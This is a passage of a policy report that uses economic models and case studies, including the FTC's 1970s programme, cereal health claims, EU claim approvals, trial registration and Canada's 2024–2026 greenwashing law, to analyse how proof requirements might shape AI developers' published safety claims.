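A developer can also usually choose a different claim. Corts used the example of a weedkiller whose maker could claim that it kills 60% of weeds instead of 80%. Similarly, an AI developer could report only that its model refused 990 of 1,000 requests written by its own staff. Suppose this narrower claim is worth 6, costs 1 to support, and has a 10% chance of rejection because the records clearly confirm it. It would earn 3 at a = 0.5, and the developer would publish it even without an agreed method for broader claims.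 A vague statement such as "we evaluated the model in line with our framework" might be worth 1 at no risk. Developers are therefore more likely to make a vague claim than to say nothing, unless customers value the narrow one.

An option with a positive average payoff can still carry a large risk. In the last row of the table, testing and publishing earns 4 on average, but the developer has a 10% chance of ending up 32 worse off. A cautious legal department might choose silence, particularly if the company would also face a long-lasting order or lose customers. Defense costs also make silence more attractive, because the developer pays them even if it wins. If every challenge costs 6 to defend and a = 0.5, both kinds of publication earn 3 less, while silence still costs nothing.

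Even when r is high and q is low, the test may also be poor, because those values show only that the tribunal can tell who ran the accepted test, which might be a short quiz that any model passes. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2018) found that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate a market in which sellers choose what information to provide. It concluded that raising the certification standard could give buyers better information and also reduce total spending on testing.

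### How readers interpret silence

The model gives silence a payoff of zero, which assumes that readers think no worse of a developer that makes no claim. Suppose instead that readers are suspicious, as in Grossman's and Milgrom's models, and that the developer loses 3 by staying silent. With the clear method, it still tests and publishes. With the vague method and a = 0.5, it loses 2 by testing, 1 by publishing untested and 3 by staying silent, so it publishes untested. Suspicious readers therefore push the developer to publish an untested claim when the tribunal can't recognise a good test.

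A published claim is worth 10 only if readers believe it, and its value will fall if they realise that most developers are guessing. Under weak enforcement, publishing an untested claim stops being worthwhile once the claim is worth less than 4.4. Below that value, a developer that did test would also lose money by publishing, unless it could show readers that it had tested.

A substantiation duty can give developers with bad results a new excuse for staying silent. A developer can say that its lawyers advised it to remove a claim, as some Canadian companies did when they took down environmental claims in 2024. If the standard is vague, this explanation is believable, because firms with good results would remove their claims too. Readers then can't tell whether a developer is hiding a bad result or avoiding an unpredictable tribunal.

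A clear method makes the excuse less convincing. In the first row of the table, a developer with a good model gives up 7 by staying silent, so readers can reasonably suspect that a silent developer failed the test or expected to fail it. To draw that inference, they must notice that the claim is missing and know that it was valuable to the developer and that the test was affordable. A hospital buying a chatbot might well notice that the card gives no error rate for medical questions. It is much less likely to notice that a trial of biological risk is missing, and it has less reason to penalize the developer for the omission.

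## What proof requirements did to claims in other markets

In the early 1970s the FTC began applying its substantiation duty to advertising across the United States, so economists could compare the years before and after. Researchers have studied four other changes: the end of a ban on health claims for cereals, a European law that requires approval for such claims, a rule that medical researchers declare their methods in advance, and legal protection for company forecasts. How far the results apply to AI depends largely on whether there was an accepted way to test the claims and whether firms could choose to stay silent.

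### The FTC's programme in the 1970s

The FTC first hoped to police advertising claims largely through publicity. In 1971 and 1972, it took one industry at a time, demanded the evidence behind companies' advertisements and put it on the public record. According to a paper by Leffler and Sauer in the FTC's *Consumer Protection Conference* (1984), this covered 148 companies in 11 industries, including makers of tyres, hearing aids and pet food. In the same volume, Higgins and McChesney report that the expected interest from consumers and challenges from competitors never came. Much of the evidence was too technical even for the FTC to evaluate, and the agency turned to bringing cases instead. AI laws that rely on published summaries could disappoint in the same way, although groups such as the Midas Project already read developers' documents closely.

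The main study of the programme is Sauer and Leffler's *Did the Federal Trade Commission's Advertising Substantiation Program Promote More Credible Advertising?* (1990). They examined changes in how heavily companies advertised, which media companies chose, the wealth of media businesses and the progress of new entrants. If buyers trust advertisements more, each advertisement sells more, and a new brand with no reputation should gain the most. Sauer and Leffler found evidence suggesting that substantiation had made advertising more credible.

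The study's four measures don't show how many factual claims companies made or whether those claims were true. Advertising could have become more credible because companies tested more and kept making claims, or because they dropped their weakest claims and left buyers with fewer but more trustworthy ones. A survey on FindLaw cites the study as showing that advertising became "more informative", but in the second case buyers could have trusted advertisements more while learning less from them.

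The programme also combined a new legal theory with tougher enforcement, so advertising might have become more credible simply because the FTC was bringing more cases. Howard Beales, an FTC official, raised this problem about earlier research at the 1984 conference. The agency brought 46 advertising cases in 1970–72, and 76% of them alleged deception. In 1973–75 it brought 60, and 73% alleged lack of substantiation.

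Earlier research produced conflicting results. Higgins and McChesney found that shares in 54 leading advertisers rose about 0.9 percentage points a month more than expected between April 1970, when the FTC announced its case against Pfizer, and the decision in July 1972. They argued that large companies gained because a test costs the same however much a company sells, so testing hurts small rivals more. Beales replied that large advertisers would also gain if the duty made advertising more believable. Leffler and Sauer found very modest effects on advertising agencies.

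They also reported that the advertising industry's own watchdog ruled 132 advertisements unacceptable in 1973–75, 143 in 1976–78 and 138 in 1979–81. This count hardly changed even though the FTC's substantiation cases peaked in 1974–76 and had almost stopped by 1982. Enforcement may have had little effect on bad advertising, or the watchdog's staff may have been able to handle only about 45 bad advertisements a year.

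Higgins and McChesney later tried to explain, in *Why Wonder Bread Lost No Dough*, why companies' share prices don't fall when the FTC announces an investigation and a settlement together. They argued that many of the claims the FTC challenges don't matter to consumers, so a company loses little by dropping them. The same may be true of an AI developer's statement about biological weapons.

Engineers knew how to test many of the products the FTC examined in the 1970s, such as tyres, air conditioners and televisions. Sauer and Leffler's result is therefore more relevant to a coding score in a launch post than to the safety section of a model card.

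### Fibre on the cereal box

By contrast, American rules on food labels loosened in the 1980s. The Food and Drug Administration had long banned health claims on labels. In October 1984 Kellogg broke the ban with a campaign for All-Bran that cited statements by the National Cancer Institute about fibre and cancer. Other cereal makers followed with their own health claims.

In *Health Claims in Advertising and Labeling* (1989), Ippolito and Mathios used each brand's market share and nutritional content to compare the years before and after the campaign. A journal version, *Information, Advertising and Health Choices*, followed in 1990. From 1978 to 1984, consumers could learn about fibre and cancer only from the government and other general sources, and they did not shift towards high-fibre cereals. From 1985 to 1987, the average fibre content of the cereal people bought rose by 7%, from 1.64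 to 1.75 grams per ounce, according to the US Department of Agriculture. Ippolito and Mathios estimated that advertising had led about 2 million more households to eat high-fibre cereals.

The products changed too. Cereals launched between 1985 and 1987 averaged 2.59 grams of fibre per ounce, compared with 1.56 for those on sale in 1984. The sodium in high-fibre cereals fell from 184 milligrams per ounce in 1978 to 164 in 1987, although manufacturers might have been expected to add salt to improve the taste while advertising the fibre.

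Two government surveys of women's diets, from spring 1985 and spring 1986, suggest that the advertising reached people whom official advice had missed. The share of smokers eating cereal with more than 2 grams of fibre per ounce rose from 3.2% to 5.4%, while the share among non-smokers barely changed. Among nonwhite women, the share rose from under 1% to 4.4%.

The study's main weakness is that it compares one market before and after a single event, so something else in those years might have made people eat more fibre. It also measured what people ate, not whether fewer of them developed cancer. Many officials disliked the results of the looser rules, and Ippolito (1993) quotes the US health secretary's complaint that the grocery store had become a "Tower of Babel". A later FTC staff report on fat and cholesterol found that health claims may have helped people improve their diets in the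 late 1980s, but the same economists wrote it, so it is not an independent check.

The cereal study also tests Grossman's theory about the box of apples. Manufacturers did not have to state how much fibre their cereals contained. In 1988, 23 of the 58 cereals that Ippolito and Mathios examined did not state it, and 21 of those 23 had no significant fibre. The exceptions were a Swiss import with no nutrition information at all and a granola with 1 gram per serving. So manufacturers disclosed the fibre in almost every cereal that had a significant amount. Fibre is cheap to measure, and by 1988 shoppers had good reason to look for it. A trial of biological risk is expensive, and customers have little reason to look for its results.

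Kellogg was in a strong position to support its claim because it could measure the fibre in its cereal and quote a respected public body on the link with cancer. After the ban ended, the FTC still required cereal makers to substantiate their advertising claims. An AI developer would be in a position similar to Kellogg's if it could quote a government testing institute's published finding about its model.

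### Europe's list of approved health claims

Under an EU regulation adopted in December 2006, a company can make a health claim about a food only if the European Commission has authorised it. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) first assesses the evidence, and the law requires that assessment to be of the "highest possible standard", as quoted in New Food's *Nutrition and health claims on functional foods in the EU*.

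EFSA rejected about 80% of the 2,758 general health claims in its main programme, and companies were already using most of the claims under review, according to Potato Business' *Watchdog rejects most health claims*. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 432/2012* (2012) gave businesses six months to adapt.

NutraIngredients' *EU rejects more than 90% of all health claims* (2016) reports a count by academics of 3,108 claims processed between 2008 and mid-2015. The Commission had authorised 261 of them. The headline overstates the rejections, because the Commission had not yet ruled on 821 claims. If those are among the 3,108, the Commission had rejected about 65% of all the claims and approved about 11% of those it had decided. Two of the academics had served on the EFSA panel that assesses health claims. According to EFSA, the number of approved claims was still just over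 260 by 2023.

Companies knew roughly what EFSA wanted, because it had issued guidance since 2007, but many disagreed with the guidance. Just Food reported an industry association's complaint that EFSA relied on randomised trials of single ingredients instead of considering whole foods, and that it rejected some claims because of how companies compiled their paperwork. The long dispute over probiotics, the live bacteria in some yoghurts, shows that a known standard does not guarantee better-proven claims. DairyReporter's *How functional food claims are regulated* (2025) describes a continuing stream of applications about microorganisms, of which the EU has authorised one. Many claims about plant products are still waiting for an assessment, according to Jukes, a food law specialist at the University of Reading.

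The clearest effect on firms was that they had to stop using rejected claims. The counts don't show how many of those claims were true, how many companies paid for better trials, or what they printed on the packet instead. A cereal maker that couldn't say its product protected the heart could still call it "high in fibre" if it met the conditions for that phrase. An AI developer can similarly switch to a narrower claim.

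The European figures are useful for estimating how many commercial claims might fail a demanding scientific standard, but they are a poor guide to how many claims companies would withdraw out of fear. A European food company learns whether a claim meets the standard before publishing it, while a developer under a substantiation duty learns this only afterwards.

### Heart trials that had to name their outcome in advance

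A company can also meet a demand for evidence by measuring many things and reporting the best result, as POM did with its two questionnaires. To guard against this in medicine, before the results are known, researchers enter their trial in a public register and name its primary outcome, the measure by which they will judge the treatment. The US government created its register, ClinicalTrials.gov, after a 1997 law.

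*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government agency, funded all the trials, each of which cost more than $500,000 a year.

| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
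| Registered in advance | None | All |
| Significant benefit on the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |

Registration could have this effect because chance alone produces some good results. If researchers measure ten independent outcomes for a useless drug at the usual 5% significance level, they have about a 22% chance of finding a significant benefit on at least one. Of the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the primary outcome. If those 12 don't overlap with the two successful trials, researchers could have announced success in 14 of the 25 (56%) under the old habits, which is almost exactly the earlier rate.

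Kaplan and Irvin looked for other explanations. The later trials used placebos about as often as the earlier ones (64% and 60%), so they did not face tougher comparisons. Publication bias is also unlikely, because researchers publish nearly all trials of this size. But ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute was more closely involved in running the later trials. Every later trial was registered in advance and no earlier one was, so the effect of registration can't be separated from the effects of other changes around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin say they can't show that registration was the cause.

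Failed trials can also become more common without any new rule. *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* found no significant benefit in 3 of 5 major fertility trials published in 2010–15 and in 9 of 12 published in 2021–25, long after leading journals began requiring registration. These are far too few trials to establish a trend.

Registration would suit some AI tests better than others. A developer can run a benchmark privately a hundred times, find the settings that give the result it wants, and then register the test as if it were new. Nobody could do this with a heart trial that takes years and costs millions of dollars. The heart trials are a much better guide to expensive studies with people, such as a trial of whether volunteers do better at laboratory tasks when they have a model. If a developer had to name the main measure of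 such a trial in advance, readers would notice if it later switched to a more reassuring one.

### Forecasts after the 1995 safe harbour

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) once kept company forecasts out of official filings because it distrusted them. According to *Credibility of Management Forecasts* (2014), it reversed that policy in 1973 and in 1979 added a safe harbour, a rule that protects a speaker who meets stated conditions. Many executives still feared lawsuits, and Skinner (1995), in *Do the SEC's Safe Harbor Provisions Encourage Forward-Looking Disclosures?*, concluded that this fear often stopped managers from issuing earnings forecasts.

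In December 1995, Congress passed a law with a stronger safe harbour for companies' statements about the future. It protects these statements if the company identifies them as such and includes clear warnings that they may prove wrong. *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward‐Looking Information* (Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson, 2001) examines 523 computer hardware, software and drug companies. After the law passed, significantly more of them issued forecasts of earnings or sales, and the average number of forecasts per company rose. The increase was larger among companies that had faced a higher risk of lawsuits, which makes it more likely that the law was the cause.

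Stanford Business School (1998) reported that forecasts from 1996 were no more optimistic than those from 1994, although critics had expected the Act to encourage exaggeration. The finding came from an earlier version of the study, which compared 1,178 forecasts from the two years with actual results. Managers had mostly added long-range forecasts of good news and short-range forecasts of bad news.

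The comparison covers only three industries for one year before and one year after the Act, so it can't show whether the effect lasted or extended to other industries. The SEC (1997) told President Clinton that a year was too short to judge the law. Phillip Stocken, an accounting researcher, later told Knowledge at Wharton that managers do slant their forecasts strategically, but less when investors are likely to find out. He thought this was a reason to reconsider the safe harbour.

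*Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure* (2007) found that companies add warnings when their risk of being sued rises but don't remove them when it falls. If AI developers behave similarly, a badly drafted proof requirement could fill model cards with defensive wording that remains even after the legislature fixes the requirement.

The increase in forecasts is good evidence that fear of liability keeps companies from publishing some honest statements. The finding about accuracy is much harder to apply to AI. Investors can compare an earnings forecast with the actual earnings within months, and they remember who was wrong. But when a developer says its model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons, no later announcement will show whether the statement was slanted.

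### Which AI claims these cases resemble

| Case | Was there an accepted test? | Could the speaker stay silent? | Closest AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC programme | For many products | Yes | A benchmark score in a launch post |
| Cereal | Yes for fibre content, with a public body's statement on cancer | Yes | A score, or a testing institute's published finding |
| EU health claims | Yes, but strict and disputed | Yes | A safety claim that needs official approval |
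| Heart trials | Yes | Not about the outcome they had registered | A registered trial with volunteers |
| Company forecasts | No, but the real figures arrived later | Yes | A promise about results that customers will soon see |

If a substantiation duty covered claims about dangerous capabilities today, developers would have to hold proof of a kind that nobody has defined, and would face a penalty if they guessed wrong. No company in the cases above was in that position. Canada's 2024 environmental claims law is a closer match.

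These studies offer even less guidance on laws like California's SB 53, which requires developers to report on catastrophic risk but doesn't name a test. The heart researchers were the only group whose freedom to withhold a bad result was limited, and they had the randomised trial, a method their whole profession accepted.

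## Canada's environmental claims law, 2024 to 2026

In June 2024, Canada began requiring companies to prove claims about their environmental record. The law described the kind of method they had to use but did not specify one. Companies could avoid the duty by making no such claims, but many already published long voluntary reports, much as AI developers publish model cards. Parliament removed the reference to a method in March 2026, after nearly two years of complaints from businesses.

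### One rule with case law and one without

Bill C-59 added to the Competition Act two rules about environmental claims. The rule for products requires "an adequate and proper test", a phrase that judges had already interpreted in cases such as Chatr's. In *Bill C-59*, a briefing note from the Institute for Sustainable Finance at Queen's University, Sood (2025) therefore saw little ambiguity in what a company needs before it calls a product recyclable or low-carbon.

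The rule for businesses covered claims about what a company as a whole does for the environment, such as having cut emissions or being on course for net zero, the point at which a company removes as much greenhouse gas as it emits. The rule required these claims to have "adequate and proper substantiation in accordance with internationally recognized methodology". The Act did not define such a methodology, and no court had interpreted the phrase.

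The Macdonald-Laurier Institute (2025), a think tank that wants the rule repealed, recounts that the government's original bill covered only claims about products. In March 2024 the Commissioner of Competition, Matthew Boswell, asked legislators to study a wider duty, because many complaints about greenwashing (misleading environmental claims) concerned whole businesses or brands. He suggested a standard of "adequate and proper substantiation". On 30 April an opposition member of a parliamentary committee proposed a version that added the international methodology requirement, and the committee voted on it less than 20 minutes later.

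| | Product claims | Business claims, June 2024 to March 2026 | Business claims since March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must have | An adequate and proper test | Adequate and proper substantiation, in accordance with internationally recognized methodology | Adequate and proper substantiation |
| Who must prove it | The company | The company | The company |
| Can private parties apply to the Tribunal? | Yes, since June 2025, with its permission | Yes, from June 2025, with its permission | No |

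The maximum fines were the same as for unproven claims about a product's performance. If nobody could calculate the benefit a company gained from a breach, the limit could rise to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue. The Macdonald-Laurier Institute estimated that a large oil sands company could owe more than C$1 billion.

### What companies took down

Days before the bill became law, the Pathways Alliance, a group of large oil sands producers, emptied its website. It blamed "significant uncertainty and risk" and said it still believed its environmental statements were accurate. Other companies and industry groups removed material too. According to the Macdonald-Laurier Institute, lawyers around Calgary were advising clients to take down any environmental claims. The federal energy minister, Jonathan Wilkinson, called the reaction a "gross overreaction".

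Sood counted at least 34 companies in the S&P/TSX Composite, Canada's main share index, that had responded by September 2024, either deleting environmental disclosures or only adding disclaimers. They made up 15% of the index, and most were in energy. Sood doesn't report how many deleted disclosures and how many only added disclaimers, which warn readers without taking information away.

The best-known withdrawal came in April 2025, when Royal Bank of Canada (RBC) dropped its goal of providing C$500 billion in sustainable finance by 2025. The bank said the new law had "restricted our ability to publicly report on several metrics". Sood left open whether this concern was well founded. RBC and four other large Canadian banks help fund the institute that published Sood's note. LawNow's *Greenwashing* reports that Canada Pension Plan Investments, which manages much of the country's pension money,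 also pulled back, dropping its target of net zero by 2050.

None of these organisations was reacting to a case that someone else had lost. According to Sood, the Competition Bureau, which enforces the Act, had intervened over environmental claims only twice since 2015 and had relied on outside expertise both times. The cases concerned Volkswagen's emissions cheating and Keurig's claim that its coffee pods were recyclable. Walker and Saryyeva (2025), in *Canadian Competition, Aussie Rules*, predicted a surge in litigation once private parties could apply to the Tribunal. But as of 8 April 2026, no public or private party had asked the Tribunal to rule on an environmental claim under the deceptive marketing provisions, according to Osler's *Further amendments to the environmental claims provisions of the Competition Act* (2026).

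An engineer in Nova Scotia came closest to an application to the Tribunal. In August 2025 he complained that EverWind Fuels, a company planning to make green hydrogen, had published neither test results nor adequate substantiation for its claims. *From greenwashing to greenhushing*, an article in the Canadian Bar Association's National Magazine, described this as the first case in the works, but by Osler's count it had not become an application by April 2026.

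So companies said less about their environmental performance because they might face a legal challenge. This probably also prolonged the uncertainty, since the Tribunal could explain what an internationally recognized methodology was only if a company made a claim and someone challenged it.

### Reports continued, with fewer promises

If the law had silenced Canadian companies in general, the number of sustainability reports should have fallen sharply. Companies describe their environmental and social record in these annual documents, and two firms count the reports every year.

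Millani's *Perception vs. Reality* (2025) examined all 211 companies in the index and found that 76% had published a report for the latest year, up from 73%. Eleven mining, oil and gas companies said they had withheld or removed sustainability content because of Bill C-59, and seven of them had published a report within the previous two years. Millani estimated that the share would have been 79% without the law, which is the figure you get by adding those seven companies. The estimate assumes that all seven gave their real reasons.

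*Climate Disclosure At A Crossroads* (2025), by the law firm Torys, found that 91% of 217 companies published a sustainability, climate or similar report, down from 95%. Several of the companies that did not publish one said they had stopped because of the new law, and nearly half were in energy.

| Measure | Source | Earlier study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies publishing a report | Millani | 73% | 76% |
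| Companies publishing a report | Torys | 95% | 91% |
| Companies disclosing emissions from their own operations and purchased energy | Torys | 88% | 86% |
| Companies with a public net-zero target | Torys | 45% | 39% |
| Reporting companies that disclosed or set targets for emissions elsewhere in their supply chains | Millani | 65% | 70% |

The levels seem to differ mainly because Torys accepted a wider range of documents, while Millani counted only reports that covered 2024 or appeared in 2025, and stopped looking on 29 August. The changes are closer than they appear, since a rise of 3 points is about six companies and a fall of 4 points is about nine, and the membership of the index also changes from year to year. The share had moved further before Bill C-59 existed. Millani (2024) reported 73%, compared with 71% the year before and 80% at an earlier point. Neither count suggests a general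 retreat from reporting.

Both are also compatible with Sood's figure of 34 companies, which came from looking at websites in the first three months of the law, before the Bureau had published any detailed guidance. A company could have deleted web pages in July 2024 and still published a report the following spring. Conor Chell, a partner at KPMG's Canadian law firm, told National Magazine that some companies had returned with disclosures "in a scrubbed or sanitized manner".

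Millani did not assess the quality of the reports, so it is harder to establish whether they became thinner. It noticed a more cautious tone, and some companies had removed emissions targets or the results of scenario analysis, which estimates how a business would fare under different climate policies. Millani thought the law might have affected the depth of disclosure more than the volume. McIntyre (2025), in *Political and market chaos leave Canadian firms divided on ESG*, quoted Millani's chief executive as saying that many companies that scaled back had cited Bill C-59, and that even companies with detailed plans were less likely to disclose them.

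Yet several of Millani's own measures of content rose. Among companies with a report, 65% described conducting scenario analysis, up from 59%, and 31% disclosed spending or financing tied to cutting emissions or adapting to climate change, up from 16%. Weak reporters dropping out doesn't explain these increases. Even if all seven lapsed companies had published reports without scenario analysis, the share would still have been about 62%. Millani advises companies on sustainability reporting, so it has an interest in presenting the practice as healthy, though the same interest might lead it to warn that legal caution was damaging reports.

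The clearest decline is in net-zero targets, for which Torys' figure fell by 6 points, or about 13 companies, compared with only 2 points for measured emissions. Companies have long had an accepted way to calculate their emissions, the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, but no comparable way to prove that they will reach net zero in 2050. One would expect this pattern if a proof requirement mainly removes claims that have no accepted test.

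Two other explanations are possible. A bare emissions figure may not be a claim about environmental benefits, in which case the rule for businesses never applied to it. Companies also had other reasons to drop targets in 2025. Two-thirds of the companies Torys studied operate in the United States, where the federal government had turned against climate policy, and Canada's securities regulators had paused work on mandatory climate reporting. Only 24% of the companies mentioned Bill C-59 or the recent changes to the Competition Act in their disclosures.

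### What companies told the Bureau

In summer 2024, the Competition Bureau asked the public how it should apply the new rules. Sood analysed 204 of the published responses. Because some industries had organised more submissions than others, Sood also gives averages that weight every sector equally.

| Theme | Responses | Share of the 204 | Average with sectors weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
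| Unintended consequences, such as less disclosure and investment | 173 | 85% | 88% |
| Difficulty of complying | 140 | 69% | 79% |
| Need for clearer rules and guidance | 109 | 53% | 50% |
| Recommended changes in policy | 88 | 43% | Not given |

Many individuals appeared to use the same template, and mining, oil and gas companies sent more submissions than any other sector. Weighting the sectors equally barely changes the first figure, so the worry about silence extended beyond oil companies. But the responses are predictions, mostly from people who expected to bear the cost, and don't show how many companies later withdrew anything.

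Respondents were troubled by different kinds of uncertainty. Avatar Innovations, which develops and funds clean technology, pointed out that a company moving an invention from the laboratory to commercial scale has to make assumptions about its benefits, and that no recognised international standard exists for doing so. Such a company could test its technology carefully and still have no method to cite. Financial companies wanted the Bureau to separate advertising from information for investors, and 65% of them asked for rules that matched those of their own regulators. Among mining, oil and gas companies, 45% wanted a safe harbour, compared with 12% across all sectors when weighted equally.

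### The guidance of June 2025

The Bureau published draft guidance in December 2024, six months after the law took effect. In the draft, the Bureau wrote that a methodology would "likely" count as internationally recognized if two or more countries recognized it. The final version followed on 5 June 2025, 15 days before private parties could begin applying to the Tribunal.

The final guidance was fairly generous. As BLG's *Canada's Greenwashing Crackdown* (2025) explains, a methodology could come from a standards body, a regulator or an industry if it was commonly accepted internationally. If no single method existed, a company could combine several or borrow one used for similar claims. The Bureau was unlikely to act against a company that followed a method that a Canadian government programme required or recommended. It also planned to leave investor communications alone unless a company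 reused them to promote its products or business. An AI regulator that adopted the same approach might leave a model card alone unless the developer quoted it in a launch post.

In one of the guidance's worked examples, described by Gowling WLG, a company says it will replace its delivery vehicles with zero-emission ones from 2025 and cut emissions by 100 tons by 2030. It calculates the reduction using the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's method for individual projects, which compares the fleet's emissions before and after the change. For other claims about the future, the Bureau expected a concrete and verifiable plan with interim targets, and steps already under way. A company that could not meet these conditions for a claim about 2050 could still describe its current work.

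The guidance did not end the uncertainty, because it binds neither the Tribunal nor private applicants. Sood found it still not detailed enough about what evidence would support a claim, but considered it an improvement, partly because it confirmed a flexible reading of "internationally recognized". Jennifer Quaid, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, thought companies were exaggerating the difficulty. She told National Magazine that the standard was "pretty low" and that the Bureau had only enough staff to pursue the worst cases.

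Millani and Torys both gathered their latest figures around the time the final guidance came out, so companies must have written many of the reports in the two counts when only the draft was available. The studies therefore can't show whether the final version led companies to say more.

### Removing the method

In its November 2025 budget, Mark Carney's government proposed to remove the methodology requirement and end private applications about business claims. It said the rules were "creating investment uncertainty" and leading some parties to slow or reverse their environmental efforts. A spokesperson told The Narwhal that companies were "withholding information" that could help to attract green investment. When The Narwhal asked for examples of companies that had slowed genuine environmental work, the department could not name any. It replied that organisations in many sectors felt unable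 to report what they had achieved. It is more plausible that the rules discouraged companies from reporting their work than that they slowed the work itself, because the law regulated only what companies said.

Parliament made both changes in Bill C-15, which became law on 26 March 2026. A company making a business claim must still have adequate and proper substantiation, and must still prove that it does. The wording is now essentially what Boswell suggested to legislators two years earlier. Private parties can still challenge claims about products, as well as business claims that they allege are false or misleading.

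KPMG's lawyers argue that the change may have made the law less clear. The deleted phrase was imperfect, but it pointed companies to established tools such as the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the standards of the International Organization for Standardization, and methods for setting science-based climate targets. Companies now have only the general words "adequate and proper" to guide them. The lawyers expect courts to interpret those words as they did in older advertising cases, where they often required objective, repeatable evidence that the company held before it published. They point out that many companies making broad sustainability claims have no such evidence.

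One weakness in the argument is that the old rule never treated a recognised method as sufficient, since the substantiation also had to be adequate and proper. Bill C-15 removed the requirement for a recognised method, so a claim that satisfied the old rule should satisfy the new one. Companies may still have lost some predictability. Before, a company that had carefully followed the Greenhouse Gas Protocol could expect the Tribunal to give this considerable weight, because Parliament had told the Tribunal to look for recognised methods. The loss matters most for claims that already had a good method. For inventions like those Avatar described, the old wording offered no help, so its removal is a clear gain. KPMG also recommends that companies commission a formal legal risk assessment of their environmental statements. It sells this service, so it benefits if companies believe the law is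 still dangerous.

The Bureau's updated guidance of 23 October 2026 gives KPMG's argument some support. According to Gowling WLG's *The Grass Is Greener… But Is The Guidance Clearer?* (2026), a company may now rely on domestic or international standards, industry practice, or its own approach to measuring environmental benefits. The evidence must be rigorous enough to establish the claim, and some approaches may require outside verification. But the guidance provides no definitive test of when a company's own method is rigorous enough or when it needs outside verification. An AI developer that designs its own evaluation for biological risk would face the same uncertainty under a general substantiation duty, with fewer established methods to use.

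Parliament could have dealt with the vagueness by naming the methods it would accept. Wren Montgomery, who studies greenwashing at Western University's Ivey Business School, was among the experts who suggested this to The Narwhal. An association of renewable energy companies had already proposed one method, the Greenhouse Gas Protocol.

### Was the missing information worth having?

Critics of the law believe it suppressed accurate and useful statements. John Pecman, a former Commissioner of Competition who now advises the law firm Fasken, argued in *Greenwashing Provision Has No Place in New Competition Act* (Pecman, 2025) that third-party audits and similar work could cost more than small companies can afford. He also argued that companies might avoid even truthful claims because a private lawsuit is expensive and embarrassing whatever the result. Two lawyers who advise companies told National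 Magazine that the work behind the claims had continued. Chell thought it had accelerated in many ways, and Lisa DeMarco saw no great difference in what companies were doing about climate change. If the lawyers are right, investors and customers stopped hearing about some real achievements.

Montgomery disagrees in Corporate Knights' *Are corporate claims of ‘greenhushing’ just more greenwashing?*, where she reserves the word "greenhushing" for companies that take real action and choose not to advertise it. She and her colleagues interviewed more than 50 wine businesses of this kind, and all but two were certified under a recognised scheme such as organic or Fair Trade. She argues that a company with real achievements usually has measurements to prove them, so one that deletes its claims rather than proving them probably had little evidence. On this view, many of the companies that fell silent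 had stopped greenwashing, as the law intended.

The wine businesses Montgomery studied also said they stayed quiet less because of strict laws than because they worried customers would lump them in with competitors who exaggerated. A proof requirement could therefore encourage honest companies to speak by removing the dishonest claims around them. But wine producers have well-known certificates to choose from, and her study covered only businesses that were already quiet. The interviews don't show what evidence an oil company had on file when it cleared its website. Montgomery was also defending a law, Bill C-59, that her research had helped to inform.

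The way companies withdrew their claims complicates the arguments both for and against the law. The Pathways Alliance removed everything, and several companies cancelled whole reports. Such reports usually contain ordinary measurements as well as ambitious promises, so some supported information almost certainly disappeared. But a company worried only about proof could have kept its measured emissions and deleted the rest. Removing everything and publicly blaming the law also put pressure on the government to change it, so these companies had a reason to draw attention to their silence, as Nike had when it withheld its corporate responsibility report.

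RBC's decision is just as hard to interpret. Quaid called the bank's explanation "a cover" and suspected that sustainable finance had not earned the returns the bank wanted. Julien Beaulieu, a lawyer researching corporate climate responsibility, thought RBC might be doing as much as before without marketing it. The general decline in claims did not trouble him, since he expected the remaining ones to be more precise and better verified. Outsiders can't tell which account of RBC is right without the metrics the bank stopped publishing.

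The concentration of withdrawals in oil and gas doesn't settle the argument either. Oil companies had more reason than most to expect a challenge, so the model of silence under vague rules predicts that they would be among the first to delete their claims. But they may also have had more claims they couldn't support.

### Data that would settle it

The most direct evidence would come from the deleted claims. Researchers could recover the web pages that Sood's 34 companies removed, randomly sample the claims, and ask independent specialists whether each company had adequate evidence when it published them. The critics would be largely right about the harm if most claims had good support, and Montgomery would be largely right if most had none. But archived pages show only what a company claimed, so the companies would have to share their internal records, which they have little reason to do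 while the Bureau can still act against them.

Comparing product claims with business claims would be easier. From June 2024 the same companies faced the same burden of proof and the same maximum fines for both, but only business claims had to follow a methodology that the law left undefined. If that vagueness made companies go silent, their business claims should have fallen further than their product claims. Researchers would have to compare claims that are similarly hard to prove, because many business claims concern the distant future and would be harder to prove under any rule. The published counts of Canadian reporting don't separate the two types.

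Researchers would also need a comparison group of companies not subject to the law. Montgomery lists Amazon, Walmart and FedEx among the large American companies that have weakened their climate promises. If American energy companies cut their environmental claims as much as Canadian ones did over the same months, politics and profits would be a better explanation than Bill C-59. Emissions data would help show whether the companies that stopped making environmental claims had kept cutting pollution.

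Some groundwork exists for measuring the quality of sustainability reports. The Institute for Sustainable Finance's *ISF TSX Fourth Edition Release* describes a five-year series of studies of Canadian reports. The fourth edition covers reports about 2023, which makes it a reasonable baseline. If later editions use the same method, they could show whether reports contained less after the law took effect, even those still published every year.

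Bill C-15 provides another chance to study the law's effect on business claims, but Parliament removed the methodology phrase and private applications on the same day, so either change could explain a return of those claims. If only claims without a recognised method return, that would suggest the phrase had been the obstacle. A return across all business claims would be more consistent with fear of private litigation. No published count yet appears to cover the period since March 2026. The Bureau updated its guidance in October, so the reports companies publish in 2027 will be the first full set written with the new version available.

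## What AI developers publish and leave out

Researchers have counted what AI developers disclose, but the counts measure different things, and none compares model cards from before and after California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Canada, by contrast, had yearly counts of company reports from before and after its law changed.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

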